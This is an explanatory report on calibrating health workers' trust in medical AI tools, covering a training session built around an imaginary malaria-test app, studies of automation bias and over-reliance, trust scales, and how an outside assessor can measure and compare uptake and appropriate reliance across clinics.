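The session below is for 16 workers who can already use their phones. Their new app, which is imaginary, reads photographs of malaria tests and gives advice about fever.

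| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Workers describe fever cases they find hard and repeat what they have heard about the app, including rumours |
| 9:45 | The trainer explains what the app can and can't detect, and on whom the provider tested it |
| 10:30 | Pairs work through ten cases; the app is right in the first six and wrong in two of the last four |
| 11:30 | The group discusses which errors people missed and why |
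| 13:00 | Each worker does 14 more cases alone; the app is wrong in four of them, in no particular order |
| 14:30 | Role play: explaining the app to a mother who then refuses it, and overriding it when a supervisor objects |
| 15:30 | Workers practise reporting a fault and learn which danger signs mean an urgent referral whatever the app advises |

The morning cases repeat the mammogram experiment on a small scale. After six correct answers, many workers will probably accept a wrong one, and they may remember that mistake better than a lecture on it. The trainer should explain the trick right afterwards so nobody feels foolish.

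The wrong answers used in a training session should come from the app's real failures where possible. In one case, the line on the malaria test is faint and the app calls it negative. In another, the app advises rest because nobody entered the child's convulsion. In a third, it recommends a medicine that the worker doesn't carry. The session also needs cases in which the app is right and most workers would be wrong, or they will learn only to override it.

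The app is wrong in 6 of the 24 cases, far more often than a good app would be. If its true error rate were 1 in 20, a realistic set of 24 cases would include only about one error, which isn't enough practice. The trainer therefore has to tell the workers the true rate, or they may think a quarter of the app's advice is wrong.

For the afternoon cases, workers write down their own answer, look at the app's answer, and then write down their final one. The trainer can then see who accepted bad advice and who rejected good advice, and can spend more time with both groups.

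Short courses can teach community health workers about illness. *Outcomes of Digital Training for Community Health Workers* describes a pilot randomised trial of 163 workers in Uganda, where five days of training with videos in Luganda improved scores on a test about pneumonia. In Rwanda, 36 workers took a four-week course on their phones about the health of mothers and newborns. They still knew more six months later, and the older workers did better on the later test than the younger ones. But these courses weren't about AI, and a knowledge test doesn't show whether a worker will contradict an AI tool in front of a worried family. Another practice session a month later would help, and so would new practice cases whenever the provider changes the app.

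### Courses that already exist

Some real courses have similar goals but include much less practice. TechChange, a training company, and Johnson & Johnson, which makes medicines and medical devices, produced a free two-hour course for community health workers worldwide. According to CHW Central's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Community Health Workers* (2026), the course aims to teach them the advantages and limits of AI tools and how to evaluate an answer before acting on it. These are the right goals, but the listing gives English as the only language and includes no evaluation data or information on where anyone has used the course.

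Medical students usually get more time. *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* describes a five-day elective in Germany with one module on AI and four on subjects such as telemedicine and robotics. The teachers evaluated it by interviewing students in small groups. The exercise in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) is closer to what students will face at work. Second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised diagnosis in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

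Officials seem to have fewer courses designed for them. The AI for Global Health Community of Practice, which began in 2023, is a network rather than a course. It connects policymakers with researchers and people who run health projects across the Global South so they can share experience. An official about to sign a contract may learn more from a colleague in another country who has already bought a similar tool than from a lecture.

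Most evaluations of AI courses for health workers are weak. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 studies with about 2,160 learners in 10 countries. Learners generally liked the courses, and some studies reported better knowledge, more confidence or changes in behaviour at work. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and none measured whether an organisation changed or patients benefited. Two thirds of the courses were introductions to AI. Many people also dropped out. In one 12-week online course in Germany, 28 of the 93 participants finished. When so many people drop out, a survey at the end mostly records the opinions of the keenest learners.

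In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their own AI literacy before and after the teaching, and the average rose from 3.57 to 4.23. This is a large effect by statistical convention, but such results can be hard to interpret because self-ratings measure how much students think they know. Teaching that makes students feel more competent without making them so may leave them more dangerous than before.

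### Whether learning about AI raises trust

Surveys suggest that people who know more about medical AI like it more. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports a British survey of 475 people, most of them current or former cancer patients. With each step up in self-rated understanding of AI in cancer care, the odds of being comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high. If 40% of people at one level were comfortable, about 63% would be comfortable at the next. But the survey can't show that understanding caused the comfort. People who like AI probably read more about it, and they may overrate what they know.

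One experiment suggests the opposite. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. Four groups read cards that described risks of chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The fifth saw only the usual small-print warning that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and rated how much they trusted such tools for health information.

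Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read cards about the risks of chatbots and 3.13 among those who had not, a moderate difference (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining why chatbots make errors had no clear additional effect. If this holds elsewhere, a teacher with one hour should probably use it to show local examples of bad health advice rather than explain how language models work.

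The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, another effect Zhou and colleagues had hoped for. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who scored higher on a two-question test of AI knowledge did report more confidence if they had read the cards, but this was one of 15 exploratory comparisons, so it may be a chance result.

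It is unclear whether the fall in trust was an improvement. The cards showed only failures, so they were bound to make chatbots look worse, and nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer. Participants' confidence about when to rely on chatbots is a poor substitute for testing their decisions, because among people who saw only the small print, those who understood chatbots least were more confident. Warnings may also be more useful if they tell people what to do. A patient can act on "Check any dose against the packet" more easily than on "chatbots invent facts". Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages worked better when they explained how to respond.

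Trust in a tool's advice can also fall while people's general view of AI improves. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports surveys from before and after a design workshop. Average trust in chatbots' advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while general attitudes to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. Knowledge of ChatGPT, which was already high, rose slightly. Perhaps participants became more hopeful about what AI could do but less impressed by what it does now.

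*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study that surveyed people in the United States, Spain and Chile twice and found that AI literacy didn't directly affect trust in AI-written news. It also describes experiments by Chiang and Yin, in which people who had been taught something about machine learning relied on a model when it performed well and relied on it less when its answers were uncertain or wrong. Teachers should want this result, but a survey of average trust could miss it.

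Some of the disagreement may come from treating AI as one thing. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) re-examines a claim that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them, and warns against lumping different tools together. For example, a nurse may reasonably learn to trust software that reads X-rays while doubting a chatbot that recommends drug doses.

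### Whether taught clinicians use AI correctly

Two randomised trials in Pakistan measured what doctors did after learning about AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the doctors first took a 20-hour course on language models that included how to recognise the models' mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. The researchers then gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked everyone to work through up to six written cases. Among the 58 who completed the trial, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%.

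Both groups in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of the model and not of the teaching. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain when American doctors got access to the older GPT-4, but the course may not explain the different results, because the trials also differed in their doctors and models. In Pakistan, the model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it, so even after the course they seem to have ignored or missed some good advice.

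The second trial tested the opposite mistake, trusting the model too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had also taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a range of about 8 to 20.

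Since only three of the six cases contained errors, the damage in those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. The doctors didn't have to look at the suggestions, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The 20-hour course didn't fully protect them from bad advice. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial can't show this because every doctor in it had taken the course.

To find out, researchers would need to choose at random who takes the course first, then give everyone the same mix of good and bad advice. This wouldn't be expensive, since both trials used written cases and fewer than 70 doctors, and it would be more useful than another survey of how confident people feel after a workshop. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which is good for patients but gives doctors less everyday practice at catching errors.

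### When mistrust is treated as ignorance

Critics also object that AI education treats justified mistrust, such as the mistrust caused by the forced injections in Central Africa, as ignorance. If the provider writes the syllabus, the lesson can easily become an advertisement, and the teacher may count anyone who remains unconvinced as a failure.

People can't judge a tool they know nothing about, and this applies to supporters as much as to sceptics. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, among people who saw only the small-print warning, those with less understanding of chatbots trusted them more. This suggests that ignorance can lead to too much trust as easily as too little, contrary to what the critics' opponents tend to assume. To judge a tool, people also need to know who profits from it, who pays if it harms them and what the provider did in the last district where it worked.

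A provider can address much of the objection by changing who teaches and who chooses the questions. Residents could list what they want to know before anyone writes the lesson, and someone the provider doesn't employ could teach it. If villagers ask about a past drug trial, the teacher should answer that before moving on to the software. Some people will understand everything and still refuse, and the teacher shouldn't try to change their minds.

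Education can also shift blame, because a company that has taught health workers about its app's mistakes may argue that a worker who accepts one is at fault. But if the app misreads faint lines on malaria tests, the company should fix it or make it decline to read those tests. Teaching workers about faint lines is useful in the meantime, but it doesn't make the company less responsible for the error.

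## Checking whether trust was earned

A provider that has consulted residents, made promises and trained health workers will want to report that people trust its tool more. An outside assessor needs to find out whether people rely on the tool more and whether that reliance is justified. The usual measures are much better for answering the first question than the second.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
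|---|---|---|
| Survey scale | How people say they feel about a tool or its advice | What they do, and whether the tool deserves their trust |
| Uptake | How many eligible people use the tool | Whether they had any alternative |
| Acceptance of advice | How often users change their answer to match the tool's | Whether the advice was right, unless someone checks |
| Refusals and data withdrawals | Who turns the tool down or takes back their data | People who object but don't know they can refuse |
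| Complaints | Problems that people report | People who don't know where to complain or fear losing care |
| Use after the project team leaves | Whether the tool lasts without extra staff and money | Whether staff choose to use it or have orders to |

Uptake is easy to count but can easily be mistaken for trust. Du and colleagues point out that someone who keeps using a chatbot may be confident in it, trying it out cautiously or short of alternatives. If the tuberculosis van has the only X-ray machine in the district, 90% uptake is weak evidence of trust. It would be better evidence if patients could have a radiologist read their X-ray on the same day and still chose the software.

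Low numbers of refusals and complaints are just as ambiguous. An assessor who checks consent with patients as they leave could also ask whether anyone told them they could refuse. Complaints may rise as trust grows, because people are more likely to complain if they expect an answer. The share of complaints that led to a change is therefore more informative than the total.

Continued use is harder to fake, but a tool can fall out of use for reasons unrelated to trust. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, reports that many AI pilots struggle once outside funding ends. Common obstacles included unreliable electricity and internet access. An assessor who finds a tool unused a year later should therefore check for power cuts and unpaid bills before blaming mistrust. Few projects get far enough for this check. Of the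 475 studies in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, only 3% reported using the AI in clinical care, mostly in pilots.

### Survey scales

Many researchers measure trust with a single question they wrote themselves rather than a validated scale. A validated scale is a set of questions that researchers have tested to see whether people understand them and whether the answers are consistent with one another and relate to people's behaviour.

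*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scale for members of the public who have just read health advice from an AI. People rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Five measure trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five measure distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". The short version has four statements and is meant for busy settings.

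A language model wrote 60 candidate statements for the scale, and software cut them to 28 by removing those that were too similar or didn't fit. Ten experts rated each statement's relevance, and their ratings cut the list to ten. Thirty members of the public then checked that the wording was clear. Next, 385 people in the UK each read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and completed the scale.

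Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, the correlation between trust scores and following the advice was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust scores therefore accounted for only about 12% of the variation in whether people followed the advice (0.35 squared). An older scale for automated systems in general had a correlation of 0.24, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation for a measure of people's general readiness to trust technology was only 0.07.

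TAIGHA measures trust in one piece of advice, not in a clinic or company. A provider working in Luganda would have to translate the statements and repeat the tests, because the validation sample included only English speakers in the UK. More importantly, Kopka and colleagues tested whether people with high scores followed the advice, not whether they followed good advice more often than bad.

The older scale has 12 statements. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it in two studies across several uses of AI. They found it valid and reliable, and also validated a short form. One of the 12 statements is "the system behaves in an underhanded manner". Kopka and colleagues doubt that patients who can't see how a system works can answer this meaningfully. The scale probably suits staff who use a tool every day better than patients who encounter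 it once.

An assessor should read the statements on a trust scale before accepting its scores. A scale used with nurses in *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* includes "I would rely on AI without hesitation". A nurse who strongly agrees gets a high score, but if her tool makes mistakes, she is the one who most needs more training.

A survey should also have separate questions about the tool, the clinician and the decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* uses one set of statements about the medical decision, another about the clinician's competence, and a question about how likely the patient would be to follow the advice.

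### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

To measure calibrated trust, an assessor has to compare people's decisions with the correct answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They searched for experiments since 2018 that measured either one through people's decisions, and found only 22 that met their criteria. Attempts to improve reliance succeeded in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six, so a provider can't assume that a programme meant to improve reliance will do so.

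Since agreement alone doesn't show reliance, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice. If nobody recorded a first answer, the researchers estimate it from people who worked without the AI. Suppose 50% of clinicians working without a tool disagree with its reading of an X-ray, but only 20% of clinicians using the tool do. The tool has changed the minds of 30 of every 50 clinicians who would have disagreed, or 60%.

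The figures in this example are invented. Community health workers use an app that reads malaria tests as positive or negative. Each worker writes down their own reading, looks at the app's reading and makes a final decision. A panel of experts later decides which reading was right. The table covers only the tests on which the worker's initial reading differed from the app's.

| | Before the programme | After the programme |
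|---|---|---|
| Workers accept correct advice | 70% | 85% |
| Workers accept wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | 30 points | 25 points |

Workers' acceptance of wrong advice rose more than their acceptance of correct advice, so they have become slightly worse at telling the two apart. The provider could still truthfully report that workers accept the app's advice more often. With perfect calibration, workers would accept all of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, a gap of 100 percentage points.

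The effect on patients depends on how often the app is right when it disagrees with a worker. Suppose there are 1,000 disagreements.

| App is right in | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 690 | 805 | +115 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 640 | 580 | −60 |

In the first row, workers initially accept 630 of the app's 900 correct readings and reject 60 of its 100 wrong ones, making 690 correct decisions. After the programme they accept 765 correct readings and reject 40 wrong ones, making 805 correct decisions. Patients are better off overall, but 20 more of them get the wrong result because a worker gave up their own correct reading for the app's wrong one. In the second row the app is often wrong, and the same change in behaviour harms more patients than it helps. The harms and benefits balance when the app is right about 57% of the time.

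That percentage is not the app's overall accuracy. Suppose the app and the workers each read 90% of tests correctly. They then make the same number of mistakes, so the app is right in only half of their disagreements. The programme would do slight harm even though the app is usually right. An assessor should also count missed infections and false alarms separately, because a missed case of malaria is usually more dangerous than a course of unnecessary tablets.

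In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, but they also gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. In total, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a breakdown that average accuracy alone doesn't show.

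The sources seem to have affected both kinds of decision. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may have been more likely to see support in a source. Still, a provider that adds citations to earn trust should check how they affect physicians' decisions when the model's answer is wrong.

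### Comparing clinics fairly

Suppose a provider offers AI-read chest X-rays at many clinics, and 60% of eligible patients accept one. The provider then starts a community programme with residents' panels and local meetings, and a year later 70% accept. The programme may have caused the rise, but so could a radio campaign, shorter queues or an outbreak that frightened people into being tested.

A fair test compares clinics that have the programme with similar clinics that don't. The provider could list the willing clinics and have someone independent choose at random which ones get it, much as researchers randomised clinical officers at Penda Health. Every clinic should have the same software version and opening hours, so that the programme is the only planned difference. If possible, the people who measure uptake should not know which clinics have the programme.

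Districts may object to leaving half their clinics out of the programme. A staged introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, avoids this because every clinic eventually gets the programme, in random order. For example, 60 clinics could form four groups of 15 that start three months apart. In each period, the researchers compare clinics that have started with clinics that are still waiting. They also have to adjust for the date, because later periods contain more clinics with the programme and uptake might have risen anyway. This design takes longer, and a software update halfway through can make the result harder to interpret. It suits a provider that can't start everywhere at once.

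Neither design can test every possible effect of community involvement. Residents' panels can choose different opening hours for different clinics, but if residents help design the software, every clinic gets the same software. Testing the effect of their help would require two versions, one designed with residents and one without.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that communities should have real authority over the criteria for evaluating health AI and over whether to deploy it. Residents might care more about how many days pass between a first cough and treatment than about uptake. The provider should publish the measures residents choose before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick whichever result looks best afterwards. The trial should still measure errors alongside residents' priorities.

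### How many clinics a trial needs

A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect. The usual calculation for a rise from 60% to 70% is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 people in each arm

An arm is one of the groups being compared, here the clinics with the programme or those without it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive: if the programme does nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if uptake really rises from 60% to 70%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary. The last bracket is the size of the rise, and because it is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

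Because the trial randomizes whole clinics rather than individuals, it needs more patients than this, as the Penda Health trial did. The increase depends on the number of patients sampled per clinic and the intra-clinic correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clinics. If the correlation is 0.05 and researchers sample 30 patients per clinic, they have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.45, because the 30 patients provide only as much information as about 12 statistically independent patients.

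Each arm therefore needs 353 × 2.45, or about 865 people. At 30 people per clinic, that is 29 clinics per arm, or 58 clinics and 1,740 people in all. If an interview costs $15 and recruiting and visiting a clinic costs $1,000 (both figures are invented), the measurement costs about $84,000, plus the cost of running the programme in 29 clinics. The provider should recruit a few spare clinics in case some drop out.

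Interviewing more people per clinic has limited benefit. With 60 per clinic, each arm still needs 24 clinics, and the total cost rises to about $91,000. With fewer than 18 clinics per arm, the trial can't reach 80% power however many patients it includes. A provider with ten clinics can't run this trial alone, but several providers could run it together. A staged introduction needs a separate calculation because it also uses comparisons over time within each clinic.

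Testing for calibrated trust in routine care would take far more people, because a good tool rarely gives wrong advice. Detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 30% takes about 353 cases of wrong advice per arm, before allowing for differences between clinics. If the tool is wrong in one consultation in ten, each arm needs at least 3,530 consultations, and more in practice because only cases where the health worker and the tool disagree count. A cheaper way is to give health workers practice cases that include wrong advice, as in a training session. This avoids exposing patients to deliberate errors, though people may be more careful in a test than during a busy clinic.

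### How often projects report and evaluate involvement

Few health AI projects report any community involvement. Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, estimated that three medical databases held about 10,880 articles on health AI by January 2023. They found 21 (0.2%) that described community involvement.

This figure is rough. The search required words such as "community" and "engage", so it would have missed projects that described their work as co-design. But the definition of involvement was generous. Twenty of the 21 articles qualified only because their data came from outside academic hospitals, and one of these was an analysis of Twitter posts. The remaining project, a tool for detecting child abuse, involved local paediatricians and child protection staff in its design.

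Public involvement seems to be more common in health research generally. *Patient Bridge Role* cites an analysis of 3,000 papers published in 2020, about a fifth of which reported it. Journals in the BMJ family require authors to include a statement about public involvement, and about 40% of these statements report some, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The two figures come from different kinds of studies, so the requirement may not explain the difference, but it does make authors say whether they involved the public. Ministries could require the same statement from AI providers.

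Two more recent reviews included only projects that had involved someone, so they can't be used to estimate how common involvement is. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* examined 40 studies that involved patients, carers or the public in work on digital tools for cancer care. At most two of the studies clearly used AI. Thirty-two dealt with design or early development, and none involved people in governing or monitoring a tool after its launch. Most measured whether people found the tool usable and acceptable, but few evaluated trust or fairness.

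Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies that involved clinical staff. Only eight described their work as co-design or something similar, and several involved staff mainly through interviews, focus groups or usability tests. Some reported that designing the tool together seemed to build trust, but these reports are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a tool that developers designed alone.

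The reviews report only that "few" or "some" projects measured an effect on trust. Researchers may lack good instruments. Nissen, Karlsson and Nørgaard (2025), in *Evaluation Tools for Patient and Public Involvement (PPI) in Health Research*, note complaints about a shortage of robust ones. The results may also be disappointing. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites two reviews that found mixed and sometimes negative effects of co-design, including conflicts with developers and raised expectations.

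Even without a trial, a provider can honestly describe what happened. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports that three advisers with experience as patients reviewed its materials and helped remove technical and promotional wording. It adds that public contributors were only consulted, had no authority over the trial and did not change its planned outcomes or analysis. An assessor can check such statements against the records.

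### A checklist for an outside assessor

The assessor should choose which clinics to visit and which participants to call, because a provider will suggest the best ones. The assessor should not combine the answers into a score, because excellent consultation can't make up for a tool that misses too many cases.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Does the tool work on local patients? | Results of a local test, with missed cases and false alarms for each main group, and the version tested |
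| Did residents change anything? | Dated record of requests and replies, the date of the contract, and a list of participants willing to take a private call |
| Can someone outside the provider stop the tool? | The written power to do so, and minutes of a meeting that considered using it |
| Would the service survive the provider's departure? | Continuity plan, bank confirmation of the reserve, and a report of the last rehearsal |
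| Has the provider kept its public commitments? | Each promise with its deadline and latest figure, confirmed by an outsider |
| Did people freely agree to the use of their data? | Consent forms, the number who refused and still received care, and a log of everyone who used the data |
| Have local people shared the benefits? | Signed licence or receipts, and confirmation from those who were meant to benefit |
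| Do users know when to reject the tool's advice? | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice, before and after training, with the number of cases |
| Can patients refuse or complain? | Refusals by clinic, complaints with replies and resulting changes, and a test call to the complaints number |
| Do people still use the tool without the project team? | Monthly use for a year after the team's last visit, with any power cuts or lapses in funding |
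| Did the programme cause the improvement it claims? | A plan published before the start, results from comparison clinics, and every outcome measured |
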